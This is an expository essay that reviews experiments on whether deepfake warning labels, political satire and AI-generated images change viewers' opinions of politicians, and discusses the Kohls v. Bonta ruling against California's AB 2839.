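If a watermark survives, a platform can use it to warn viewers that a picture is fake. Laws in the European Union and California increasingly require such labels, in the expectation that people will discount what they know is made up. Psychologists have begun to test that expectation, mostly with videos that could fool unwarned viewers. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, a University of Bristol study, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found that about half of viewers still relied on a faked confession after reading that it was fake.

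### A faked confession to taking a bribe

Clark and Lewandowsky ran three preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. The first two used a one-minute video in which John Carter, an invented local government official, admits to taking a bribe. He is in a bar and seems not to know he is being filmed. In the transcript published with *Seeing is Believing*, an earlier version of the paper, he adds that the money is in a safety deposit box in Jersey.

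The researchers filmed an actor playing Carter and made the fake by swapping in another actor's face. They used the unaltered recording as the real version. A control group watched that recording with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words, so they saw Carter but learned nothing about a bribe.

Before the video, some participants read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, and the rest read no warning. Afterwards, everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake. Both scales ran from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with "impossible to say" in the middle, which is the sensible answer about guilt for someone whose only evidence is a fake. Participants also explained their ratings in their own words, and two raters sorted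 the explanations by whether they relied on the video, the warning, both or neither.

The first experiment had 175 American participants and compared only the control group with people who saw the fake after the specific warning. The second, with 275 Americans, combined both versions of the video with all three levels of warning and added a control group. The third had 223 British participants and a new story, in which a vegan influencer called Amelia Palmer apologises for eating a burger. Generative AI made that fake from three minutes of footage of the actor. The third experiment had no generic warning and no control group.

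The table gives the share of each group who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake | Not tested | Not tested | 53.3% |
| 1 | Control | 12.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 2 | Fake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| 2 | Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| 2 | Control | 10.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
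| 3 | Fake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
| 3 | Real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

In the second experiment, the specific warning removed about half of the fake's effect. The unlabelled fake raised the share by 76 percentage points over the control group, and the fake with the warning raised it by 37. Measured by average guilt ratings, the warning removed nearly two thirds of the effect. Clark and Lewandowsky write that "most participants" relied on the fake despite the warning, which is true of the first and third experiments but not quite of the second, where 16 of 34 did. With groups that small, a few people answering differently would change the percentages noticeably.

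In the first experiment, participants also rated Carter's fitness for public office, the measure in the Bristol experiments closest to a political judgement. Those who had seen the fake with its warning rated him 1.3 points lower on the seven-point scale than the control group did.

The generic warning lowered guilt ratings for the fake about as much as the specific warning did, but it didn't make people more likely to think the video was fake. It also lowered the ratings for the real confession. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings because they make people doubt genuine footage. The specific warning also made people doubt the real video when the researchers put it there, and a guilty official could exploit that.

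### The viewers who believed the warning

Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at viewers who said, after watching, that the video was a deepfake, because people who ignored the warning because they didn't believe it would show little about the influence of known fakes. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said it was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 (53.8%) still relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. So did 21 of 47 such viewers in the second experiment and 15 of 30 in the third.

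This is their most striking result, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. Warnings were assigned at random but belief in them was not, so the believers may differ from the control group in other ways. In the second experiment, the believers included people who had read only the generic warning, which never said that this particular video was fake. "Believed" also seems to cover everyone who answered at least "maybe yes", and a person can consistently think that the video may be fake and that Carter may be guilty.

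Clark and Lewandowsky concede another explanation, which they call "nested fiction". Carter doesn't exist, so participants were judging a fake video inside an invented story, and some may have taken the confession as a plot device that established what Carter did. The researchers point out that people often judge film characters guilty, and they take this as a sign that participants can assess fictional people normally. But the comparison seems to better support the nested fiction explanation, because a film audience that calls the villain guilty is reporting the plot, not weighing evidence. None of the written explanations mentioned confusion about the story, but participants who hadn't noticed their confusion would be unlikely to mention it.

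Clark and Lewandowsky doubt that participants ignored the warning because they suspected a trick. Nobody's explanation hinted at such a suspicion, and the video also influenced those who accepted the warning.

The attention check may also have biased the results. In the first two experiments, people who watched the confession had to remember where Carter had hidden the money, which he mentions in the last few seconds. The researchers excluded 29 people from the first experiment and 49 from the second for failing the check. Anyone who stopped listening after reading that the video was fake would have failed, so the check could have removed some of the people on whom the warning worked best.

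A much larger follow-up makes chance an unlikely explanation. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 British participants each. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a faked podcast clip in which a witness names a local politician as the driver. A warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but not to the level of people who had seen no clip. Some participants also heard a voiceover saying the witness had convictions for fraud. The warning and the voiceover together removed only about half of the clip's effect.

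The people and the accident were again invented, so the nested fiction problem remains. The warning also said the content was "likely to be false", which leaves some chance that the accusation is true, so a slightly higher guilt rating is a reasonable response.

### Why a false story can outlast its correction

*Continued influence* is the effect that information has on people's judgement after they have been told it is false. Psychologists usually study it with written stories. In a typical story, a warehouse burns down and an early report blames carelessly stored flammable materials. A later report retracts this. When asked why the fire spread so fast, many readers still mention the flammable materials. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, even readers who demonstrably remember the correction do this.

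One explanation is that people build a mental model of an event and dislike gaps in it. Without the flammable materials, the fire has no cause, so readers go back to the explanation they had. Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) explain in *Did he or didn't he?* that supplying another cause, such as arson, can eliminate the effect. Another explanation, described in *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, is that a false claim can come to mind automatically while the memory that it was false does not.

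Pictures may make both problems worse. According to research cited in *Beyond (Mis)Representation*, people take in visual information with less effort than words, and images help them form and retrieve memories. A viewer can picture Carter laughing over his wine much more easily than a line of text about deepfakes.

*Changing Beliefs about Past Public Events with Believable and Unbelievable Doctored Photographs* provides some direct evidence for still photographs. Nash showed people pictures of the 2012 Olympic torch relay in London or the 2011 royal wedding, with protesters and unrest added. The pictures had small effects on some of their beliefs about those events, and the effects were similar when a disclaimer or deliberately clumsy editing made the fakery obvious. Nash suggests that the pictures made the false scene easier to imagine or more familiar, even if people didn't trust them.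 But protests at a royal wedding are plausible, so the findings may not apply to pictures of implausible events, such as a president's election as pope.

Continued influence is less reliable when the false claim is about someone's character. Mickelberg and colleagues gave participants a list of things that a man called John had done, most dull and one bad, such as having an affair with his best friend's wife. They then retracted the bad one. The retracted claim kept some influence on impressions of John in one of their three experiments, and participants discounted it completely in the other two. Spearing and colleagues think the accusation in their own study kept its influence because it was about a specific event. Someone must have been driving in the hit-and-run, and they gave participants no other suspect.

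### Joe Biden's real and invented statements

*Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reports a much more encouraging result with a real president. Its 204 participants, whose average age was under 22, watched 51 short clips of Joe Biden. In 27 of them he said things the researchers had made up, and a label under every clip said whether it was real or fake. Later in the session, participants correctly identified 93.8% of the fake statements and 84.2% of the real ones.

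The invented statements made the task easier. Some were believable, such as a call to wear masks until at least 2023, but others had Biden saying that nobody should own any gun except a musket, or that Texas should leave the country. Participants who found the fakes more believable were worse at telling the two kinds apart. The researchers had no group that watched the clips without labels, so they can't say how much of the participants' good memory was due to the labels and how much to the implausible statements.

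Participants rated how much they liked Biden before and after the clips. The average went from 3.68 to 3.77 on a seven-point scale, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is the study's most relevant result for pictures of famous officials, but everyone also watched 24 real clips of Biden, which could have offset any damage from the fakes.

People who liked Biden were somewhat worse at remembering which statements were fake, at least in the regression analysis. The researchers suggest that viewers look more closely at a speaker they distrust. If the same is true of glorifying images, a leader's admirers would be the most likely to forget that the scene never happened.

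### Labels on policy arguments and news pictures

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, PNAS Nexus, February 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as paying college athletes or importing medicines. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed that increase by about a tenth of a point compared with no label, and the results are hard to reconcile with a reduction of more than about two points. Of the readers who saw a label, 92.0% believed it.

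The researchers needed arguments that would persuade somebody, so they chose topics on which few people have firm opinions. They also corrected factual errors in the texts, and "expert AI model" is a more flattering label than any platform would use. Most importantly, the label didn't say that anything was false. The quality of an argument for paying athletes depends on its reasons, not on who wrote it, so readers who ignored the label weren't making a mistake. A confession, however, counts as evidence only if the person really made it.

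Political satire often works more like the policy argument. Ken Paxton used an animated dance to accuse John Cornyn of being too friendly with a Democrat, and a viewer can accept or reject that accusation without believing the dance was real. A label would probably take little away from the joke and do little to protect Cornyn, so satirists have good reason not to fear labels.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on still pictures. The researchers showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with AI-made images that journalists or fact-checkers had called misleading, some of them of politicians and religious leaders. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. In the second, a label that also warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief by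 0.34 standard deviations. The plain AI label hardly changed how willing people were to share or like the post. People may share a picture they know is fake because it is funny, so this doesn't mean the label failed.

### What viewers thought of a stranger called Chris

Five years before the Bristol paper came out, Hughes, Fried and colleagues ran seven experiments with 2,558 people for *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions*. Participants watched or listened to a genuine or fake recording of an unknown man called Chris saying either very pleasant or very unpleasant things about himself. The fakes shifted their stated opinions of Chris 91% as strongly as the genuine recordings did.

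The recordings also influenced people who correctly said afterwards that theirs was fake. Their opinions of Chris after the pleasant and unpleasant versions differed by more than two standard deviations, which is a very large gap. But nobody had warned them beforehand, so some may have begun to doubt the recording only when the researchers asked about it. Others were probably guessing, because participants were only moderately good at telling fakes from genuine recordings. Chris also had no reputation outside the experiment, so anyone who disregarded the recording had nothing else to judge him by.

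Headlines about whether labels "work" tend to treat all these results as answers to one question, but the researchers measured different things.

| Study | What viewers were told | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Lewandowsky | The video is fake | Judgement of an invented person's guilt | The warning reduced the fake's influence but didn't remove it |
| Tenhundfeld and colleagues | Which clips are fake | Memory of the source, and liking of Biden | Good memory, no clear change in liking |
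| Gallegos and colleagues | An expert AI wrote the text | Opinion on a policy | The label made no clear difference |
| Wittenberg and colleagues | The image is AI-made, altered or misleading | Belief in a claim, and willingness to share | Belief fell, but the plain AI label hardly affected sharing |
| Hughes and colleagues | Nothing beforehand | Liking of a stranger | The fake influenced even those who spotted it |

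These findings are compatible, because a viewer can remember that a clip was fake and still think less of the person in it. Good memory for labels, as in the Biden study, therefore doesn't prove that labels protect reputations. An unchanged opinion about college athletes also doesn't prove that people disregard labels on faked evidence.

### From an invented official to a famous one

Carter's viewers had to decide whether he took a bribe, and the fake confession suggested that he had. A picture of the president in papal robes is different because nobody has to decide whether he is the pope. A label has no false belief about an event to correct, so if the picture has a lasting effect, it must be on the viewer's impression of the president.

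Impressions of a famous official should be harder to change. Carter's viewers had known him for only a minute, while most adults have watched a president for years and already like or dislike him. The steady ratings of Biden fit this. Spearing and colleagues suggest that warnings may work better when a fake contradicts what a well-known person has said or done, though they haven't tested this.

However, firm views don't always protect the official. Mickelberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Thorson in which invented candidates were falsely accused of taking donations from a convicted felon. Even after a correction, the accusation hurt a candidate among supporters of the other party, but not among supporters of his own. The effect of a fake may therefore last longest when it confirms what viewers already think. There is also some evidence that fakes damage real politicians. In *Deepfake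 videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reported on an experiment with fakes of Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma, in which support was lower even among viewers who suspected a fake.

The Bristol results apply much better to officials whom hardly anyone knows. Most voters know almost as little about a county judge or a newly elected mayor as the study's viewers knew about John Carter. If a generator makes a photorealistic picture of that judge pocketing an envelope of cash, an "AI-generated" label may leave much of the damage in place. The same is true of private people such as Nekima Levy Armstrong, whom most Americans first saw in pictures of her arrest. Developers therefore shouldn't rely on a label alone for believable scenes of wrongdoing or disgrace.

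Clark and Lewandowsky say that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes. That is reasonable for faked confessions, but their experiments don't support extending it to absurd pictures, which they didn't test. They deliberately avoided satirical videos because they thought people might respond to satire differently.

The experiments may also understate the risk from repeated exposure to flattering pictures of famous people. Clark and Lewandowsky showed each participant a single video once, while Prabowo Subianto's campaign and Donald Trump put out such pictures again and again. One heroic picture may have no effect on a viewer who knows that it is fake, but none of these researchers tested the effect of seeing them for months.

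## Experiments with fakes and satire that viewers did not take as real

The Bristol experiments used invented people. Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam and three colleagues instead faked speeches by real politicians for *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (*Communication Research*, 2026). Viewers largely recognized the speeches as fake because the words were so out of character, but they still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Comedians seem to get much the same result without deceiving anyone, so it is hard to say exactly what a developer should object to.

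### Faked speeches by Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma

The researchers recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021 and questioned them at the start, two days later, and three days after that. Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a fake. In the American fake, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol and suggested that Americans needed to fight to win their country back. In the Dutch one, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, gave an extremist speech about protecting Dutch traditions from foreign influences.

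Petrova reports that people in both countries found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. Petrova doesn't say how far they fell in either country. Opinions fell most among people who had previously supported the politician. Those who disliked Pelosi or Buma hardly changed their opinions, mostly because they already rated the politician so low. Hearing Pelosi appear to defend the Capitol riot didn't make the Americans view the riot more favorably. Most of the decline in opinions of the politicians had disappeared by the end of the week.

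Seeing the video twice made Americans think even less of Pelosi, although they didn't find it any more believable the second time. Two viewings are far fewer than people would get from months of posts, but this is at least a hint that repetition can matter when belief stays low.

The researchers also tested two remedies. Some participants read tips on spotting fabricated news before the video, which had almost no effect. Others read a point-by-point refutation of the speech right after the video, which made them believe it even less but didn't restore their opinion of the politician. But in another experiment, which used faked scandals about an innocent politician, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases removed it.

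Petrova's claim that deepfakes hurt politicians "even when viewers realize they are fake" goes a little further than these results. Although the average believability rating was low, a minority of viewers may have believed the deepfake completely, and they could account for much of the fall. The fact-check is better evidence for the claim, because if belief caused the fall, lowering belief should have reversed some of it.

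People may also mean different things when they call a political video unbelievable. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025), in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality*, analysed what 601 people wrote after watching one of three faked videos of Pelosi. In one she called for the two parties to come closer together, much as she had in real life. In the others she attacked her own party or praised the Republicans. People who distrusted the plausible version mostly thought that Pelosi was being insincere, whereas those who distrusted the implausible versions also questioned the footage. Viewers who thought only that Pelosi was insincere had accepted the video as real and judged her character by it. Some of the disbelief in the larger experiment may also have been about the speaker's sincerity.

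*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an odder result. Its 1,187 American and Dutch participants found a plausible fake of a prominent Democrat much more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones harmed her more. This probably doesn't mean that absurd pictures are worse than believable ones.

Implausible statements are usually also more shocking, and the shock may have caused the harm. The "implausible" videos in this research were still realistic footage of a politician talking, so viewers could doubt them but couldn't be sure they were fake, whereas a picture of a president crowned pope is obviously fabricated.

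Viewers of faked political videos rely heavily on what they already know about the speaker. According to *They would never say anything like this! Reasons to doubt political deepfakes*, people doubted a faked speech more because its content seemed unlikely than because of technical glitches.

### A student's fakes of two Irish politicians

For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), Gillian Murphy and her colleagues asked a first-year undergraduate to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could with easily available online tools and no special training. He made up damaging but plausible stories about Simon Harris, now Ireland's deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. Each of the 443 participants received one fake story between two true ones, as text, audio, or a video with a headline and text.

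Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters, but may not beat plain text*, reports that 6% of people who read the text version falsely remembered the event. The share was 14% for audio or video and 25% for a better video made with a paid service.

Attitudes moved much less predictably. The fakes of McDonald had no effect on people's willingness to vote for her. According to Hedrih, the paid-service video of Harris cut willingness to vote for him by 23% and the audio by 31%, but the largest fall reported in the paper's abstract is 20%. Whichever figure is right, fakes made by the same student with the same tools reduced willingness to vote for one politician and not the other. The deepfakes also weren't consistently more effective than plain text.

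Between 76% and 78% of participants picked out the fake story, but only when the researchers asked, after the opinion questions. A third of them also called a true story fake, so some of the correct answers probably came from general suspicion. The Irish experiment is therefore less informative than the Dutch and American one about fakes that people disbelieve from the start. It is more useful for estimating the damage to expect from a believable fake, which is modest at most.

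The researchers followed up with 300 people after telling participants the truth and found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. This result and the fading effect in the Pelosi experiment are reassuring about isolated fakes, but not about fakes posted just before a vote.

Two larger US experiments in autumn 2020, with 5,724 respondents, also found little evidence that deepfakes fool voters or change views of politicians more than other formats do, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. People tended to doubt a scandal if it reflected badly on their own party. Pelosi's supporters changed their views the most, possibly because they thought more highly of her to begin with, even if they were harder to convince. The review *Can deepfakes manipulate us* found 22 relevant papers, eight of which measured some effect on beliefs,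 and concluded that it was too early for firm answers.

### Tina Fey's Sarah Palin

In 2008 the comedian Tina Fey impersonated Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice-president, on the American sketch show *Saturday Night Live*. Viewers could get the joke without mistaking Fey for Palin. East Carolina University's *Political Humor ‘No Laughing Matter’* recounts that the political scientists Jody Baumgartner and Jonathan Morris and their student Natasha Walth studied the sketches' influence on young adults, which they called the "Fey Effect".

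Researchers surveyed people aged 18 to 24 from universities across the country online, once in late September 2008 and again just before the election. Truthout's *Was Sarah Palin's Image Hurt by Tina Fey* reports that those who had watched Fey's parodies of Palin were more likely to think badly of her, but only if they were Republicans or independents, since Democrats already disliked her. In the Pelosi experiment, too, opinions fell most among people who had thought well of the politician beforehand.

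This evidence is weaker than the Pelosi experiment's because the researchers didn't decide who watched Fey. Young Republicans who already had doubts about Palin may have been more eager to see Fey make fun of her. People who follow political comedy probably also saw more of the real Palin in those weeks, and may have disliked what they saw.

Cartoons may have similar effects. In *No laughing matter*, Baumgartner (2013) studied young adults who watched animated online clips that harshly criticised the candidates in the last months of the same campaign. They rated public officials, the government and the news media lower than people who hadn't watched. So drawing a politician as a cartoon doesn't make the picture politically harmless, and it may also lower opinions of people and institutions that the cartoonist wasn't mocking.

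Satire doesn't reliably persuade. In *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (2022), Burgers and Brugman combined studies of satirical news that had 22,969 participants in total. They found only limited evidence of persuasion, and the results varied with study design. The Fey effect is therefore a poor guide to the effect of the average joke. It shows what a very popular impression of a little-known candidate may have done, which is still a problem for any rule against changing people's opinions.

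### Stephen Colbert's conservative viewers

Satire can also fail to make its point even when everybody sees the joke. On *The Colbert Report*, the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative commentator and rarely broke character. In one interview about global warming, he asked what was wrong with melting ice when Greenland might "actually turn green". LaMarre, Landreville and Beam showed 332 American students a clip of him (*The Irony of Satire*, 2009). Conservatives and liberals found him about equally funny, but conservatives were more likely to say that he only pretended to be joking and meant what he said.

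Journalists took this to mean that conservatives didn't realise the show was satire. Heather LaMarre corrected them in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Truth or Satire*. She said conservative viewers did understand that Colbert was parodying a conservative but, unlike liberal viewers, thought his real target was liberals.

Baumgartner and Morris (2011) found in *The 2008 Presidential Primaries and Differential Effects of 'The Daily Show'* that young viewers of Colbert rated the Republican candidates more highly, while viewers of *The Daily Show*, whose host mocked Republicans more openly, rated them lower. Colbert's parody may have helped the people he was parodying, but a survey of this kind can't rule out that young people who already liked Republicans enjoyed his show more.

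This is awkward for a developer who wants to allow mockery of officials but restrict flattery of them. A picture of the president in papal robes has no host to step out of character and explain it. Trump's critics may see a vain man in a costume, while his admirers may see a good joke at the critics' expense. Students couldn't agree on what Colbert meant even after watching him talk, so software that has only a short prompt to go on has little chance of sorting such pictures into praise and attack.

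### Flattering pictures, which hardly anyone has tested

Hardly any experiments have tested glorifying images. Researchers have mostly tested fakes that attack someone, although Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, argue that deceptive ones are only a fraction of political deepfakes. Flattering fakes are not new, so novelty doesn't explain the gap. *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)* mentions a video that Trump posted in May 2020, in which somebody had put his face into the film *Independence Day*.

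The closest evidence comes from experiments in which Hughes and colleagues showed viewers pleasant fakes of Chris, a stranger whom the viewers knew only from the experiments.

One guess from the Pelosi experiment is that a heroic picture of a leader may do little to change the minds of his fans or enemies. His devoted admirers can't think much better of him, just as Pelosi's opponents couldn't think much worse of her. Such a picture could still move people without a settled opinion, such as the young Indonesians who had no memory of Prabowo Subianto as a general. If so, glorifying images matter most for new candidates and for established ones with new voters.

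To test this, researchers could show people a picture of a leader as a muscular soldier, tell them plainly that it is AI-made, and compare their responses with those of people who saw an ordinary photograph of him. The researchers would need to ask whether the leader seems strong, healthy and brave, since hardly anyone would say they believed the muscles were real. They would also need to show the pictures repeatedly over several weeks and include a drawn version. Until someone does this, developers who call glorifying images either harmless or dangerous are guessing.

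### Is changing somebody's opinion a harm?

Deepfake researchers usually count a fall in a politician's ratings as damage, which is reasonable when they have invented the speech that caused it. The same measure would fail as a general standard for refusing pictures, because most political criticism is meant to lower a politician's ratings. It would badly misjudge four of the cases above.

| Material | Did opinion of the politician fall? | Did the criticism depend on an event that never happened? |
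|---|---|---|
| Pelosi sympathising with the rioters | Yes, for some days | Yes |
| The fake story about Harris | Yes, in some formats | Yes |
| The fake story about McDonald | No | Yes |
| Fey's impression of Palin | Probably, among young Republicans and independents | No |

A developer who refused only pictures that lower people's opinion of an official would block Fey's satire and allow the fake about McDonald. The same rule would exclude effective political cartoons and real photographs of a minister asleep in parliament. The developer would also have to predict each picture's effect, which the Irish researchers couldn't have done for their own two stories.

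Defenders of tighter rules can reply that a photorealistic fake differs from a cartoon because it looks like evidence. The Irish study supports this for memory, since people remembered the false event about four times as often after the best video as after the text. The support is much weaker for opinions, which text often changed as much as video did. People can also take in content that looks artificial. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing*, gave a presenter in a lesson about viruses a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Viewers found the lesson less credible but learned about as much. Realism is therefore a good reason to worry about false beliefs, but only a weak one to worry about persuasion.

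Another reply is that a newspaper cartoonist draws perhaps one picture a day, while a campaign with a generator can make thousands. Stanusch and colleagues found that most of the AI imagery they saw under #trump and #zelensky mocked people in authority, often by turning them into toddlers. Even if the effect of one fake fades within a week, a steady supply could keep renewing it, and a second viewing of the Pelosi video did add to the damage. This is a fair argument for limits on bulk production, such as OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging, but not for refusing one person's picture of the president as a toddler. Thousands of citizens who each make one joke also produce a lot of mockery, and they should be free to do so.

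The more convincing reply is that some fakes tie a person to an act that never happened. Pelosi never defended the rioters, so a viewer who thinks less of her for it is blaming her for something she didn't do, even if he half knows that. Fey exaggerated Palin, a real candidate whom the audience could also watch for themselves. A viewer who decided from the sketches that Palin wasn't ready for office might have been unfair to her, but he could defend his opinion without claiming that any sketch had really happened. The useful test is whether the criticism would still hold if the viewer fully remembered that the scene was invented. A minister drawn as a donkey passes easily, as does John Cornyn's fabricated dance with Jasmine Crockett, but a fake picture of a judge pocketing an envelope of cash fails because the criticism depends on the judge having taken the money.

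One objection to this test is that caricature also leaves impressions. People who saw Fey's sketches, for example, were more inclined to describe Palin as rural. But voters can argue about whether a candidate seems rural, vain or weak, and check that impression against the real person. An allegation that a judge took a bribe on a particular evening is a factual claim, which she can't rebut by making a better impression in public.

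Passing the test isn't enough to make a picture acceptable. Flattery and Miller (2024) point out in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* that whether a deepfake is honest does not always determine whether it is morally permissible. Sexual pictures of officials are the obvious example, because they would be objectionable even if the official's ratings went up.

Flattering pictures can also fail the test. A picture of Trump building a border wall with a magic ring doesn't credit him with any particular achievement, and voters who like it presumably liked him already. But a photorealistic picture of a leader carrying a child out of a flood credits the leader with a rescue. If the rescue never happened, viewers' admiration rests on a false event, as the anger at Pelosi did, and a developer has the same reason to refuse the picture or draw it as a cartoon.

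## Kohls v. Bonta and the protection of satire in American law

American judges have long asked whether anybody could reasonably take a piece of satire as a claim of fact. They ask because the First Amendment stops the government, including courts that order cartoonists to pay damages, from restricting speech without a very good reason. *Kohls v. Bonta*, which a federal court in Sacramento decided in August 2025, was an early test of how that protection applies to AI-made fakes of politicians.

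### Four Supreme Court cases on satire and falsehood

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued over an advertisement that described police mistreatment of civil rights protesters and got some details wrong. A jury awarded him $500,000. The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that an official can win damages for a false statement about his conduct only by proving *actual malice*, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Court wanted people to be able to criticise officials without risking ruinous damages over an honest mistake.

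That rule does little to protect satirists, who know that their scenes are invented. *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) gave them further protection. Hustler had printed a mock advert in which the preacher Jerry Falwell recalls drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse, with a small note saying it was a parody. The jury found that nobody could reasonably take this as fact, but it still awarded Falwell damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award. It held that a public figure must show a false statement of fact as well as actual malice to recover such damages, however outrageous the parody. The Court also praised the tradition of political cartoons, including an early one that showed George Washington as an ass.

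In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a newspaper argued that its sports columnist was expressing an opinion when he suggested that a wrestling coach had lied under oath. The Court disagreed, because it is possible to prove whether somebody lied under oath. But it kept the protection for statements that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts about a person. This matters for developers who turn photographs into cartoons, because a cartoon of a real judge pocketing an envelope of cash may still imply that she took a bribe, even though it no longer looks like evidence.

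In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor, as a member of a California water board had done. No opinion had a majority, but six of the nine justices agreed that a statement doesn't lose all First Amendment protection merely because it is false. The government usually has to show something more, such as fraud, defamation or the impersonation of an official.

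### The Kamala Harris parody and AB 2839

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published one titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". It combined real footage of Harris, then vice-president and a candidate for president, with an AI imitation of her voice describing her as "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it the same day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, wrote that manipulating a voice in such an advert "should be illegal". He signed two bills on 17 September, and Kohls sued that day. On 2 October Judge John Mendez blocked most of one of the laws, AB 2839, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024), which recounts these events.

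The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer and blogger, later joined the case. Alliance Defending Freedom and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute represented the satirists. In their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025), the two legal groups wrote that an early version of the bill had exempted satire, but that the state senate removed the exemption after Newsom's post.

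AB 2839 applied to digital fakes that a reasonable person would mistake for "an authentic record" of what they show. It barred people from knowingly distributing such a fake of a candidate if it was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of election. It also covered fakes of officials and voting equipment that could falsely undermine confidence in a result. The ban began 120 days before an election and, for some content, lasted until 60 days after it. Candidates, election officials and anyone who saw a forbidden fake could sue the person who posted it.

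Satire was exempt only if it carried the notice "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody" (or "This image", and so on). The notice had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text in the video. At that size, it would have filled the entire frame of Kohls's video.

### California's defence of the law

California's main argument was that AB 2839 did not restrict ordinary satire. The California Attorney General's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) gives as examples Donald Trump as Superman, Harris crossing the Delaware in George Washington's place, and Newsom taking the first step on the moon, none of which a reasonable person would believe. The picture of Trump as pope belongs in the same category.

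The state had also borrowed the law's limits from cases that satirists rely on. The reasonable-person test follows *Milkovich*, and the law punished only people who knew that the content was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, as in *Sullivan*. The state's lawyers denied that this would make the state a judge of political truth, because whether Harris spoke certain words is a question of fact, unlike whether a tax plan will work.

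Faked recordings of politicians can also do real harm. Shortly before the New Hampshire primary of January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Anyone who stayed home because of the call missed the chance to vote, and a later correction could not give it back.

California then had to explain why milder remedies wouldn't be enough. Its expert called political deepfakes "sticky", meaning that they keep influencing people who have learned they are fake. The state argued that corrections spread more slowly than fakes, that officials can't see into encrypted chats and private groups, and that voters may not learn the truth about a late fake before they vote. Defamation law protects a candidate's reputation but not public confidence in the vote count.

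The Bristol experiments support the point that a fake can keep influencing people even after they are told it is fake. But California overstated its case when it wrote that labelling or debunking "cannot undo the harm", since fact-checks have sometimes completely removed the effect of a faked scandal.

Kohls had put the word "parody" in his title, but Musk's post of the video didn't mention it. The state's best point was that people who saw the video there got no such notice, which a label inside the video would have given them.

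### Why Judge Mendez struck it down

Mendez gave his final ruling on AB 2839 on 29 August 2025, in the same court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025). Both sides accepted that the law restricted political speech because of its content, so it had to survive *strict scrutiny*, which requires a state to show that its restriction serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way of doing so. Mendez agreed that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections.

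In Mendez's view, the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as by topic, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate and ignored those that helped one. The text is arguably a little broader, since a flattering fake of one candidate could harm another's chances, but he didn't read it that way. On his reading, a fake photograph of a governor taking a bribe would have been illegal before an election, but one of him carrying a child out of a flood would have been legal, so voters would have had no protection from false praise.

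The comparison with defamation failed because AB 2839 lacked the features that keep defamation law narrow. Only the person whose reputation suffered can sue for defamation, but AB 2839 let any viewer sue over a fake that was "reasonably likely" to do harm, even if it had harmed nobody. A politician's supporters could therefore have worn a satirist down with lawsuits even if they lost every one.

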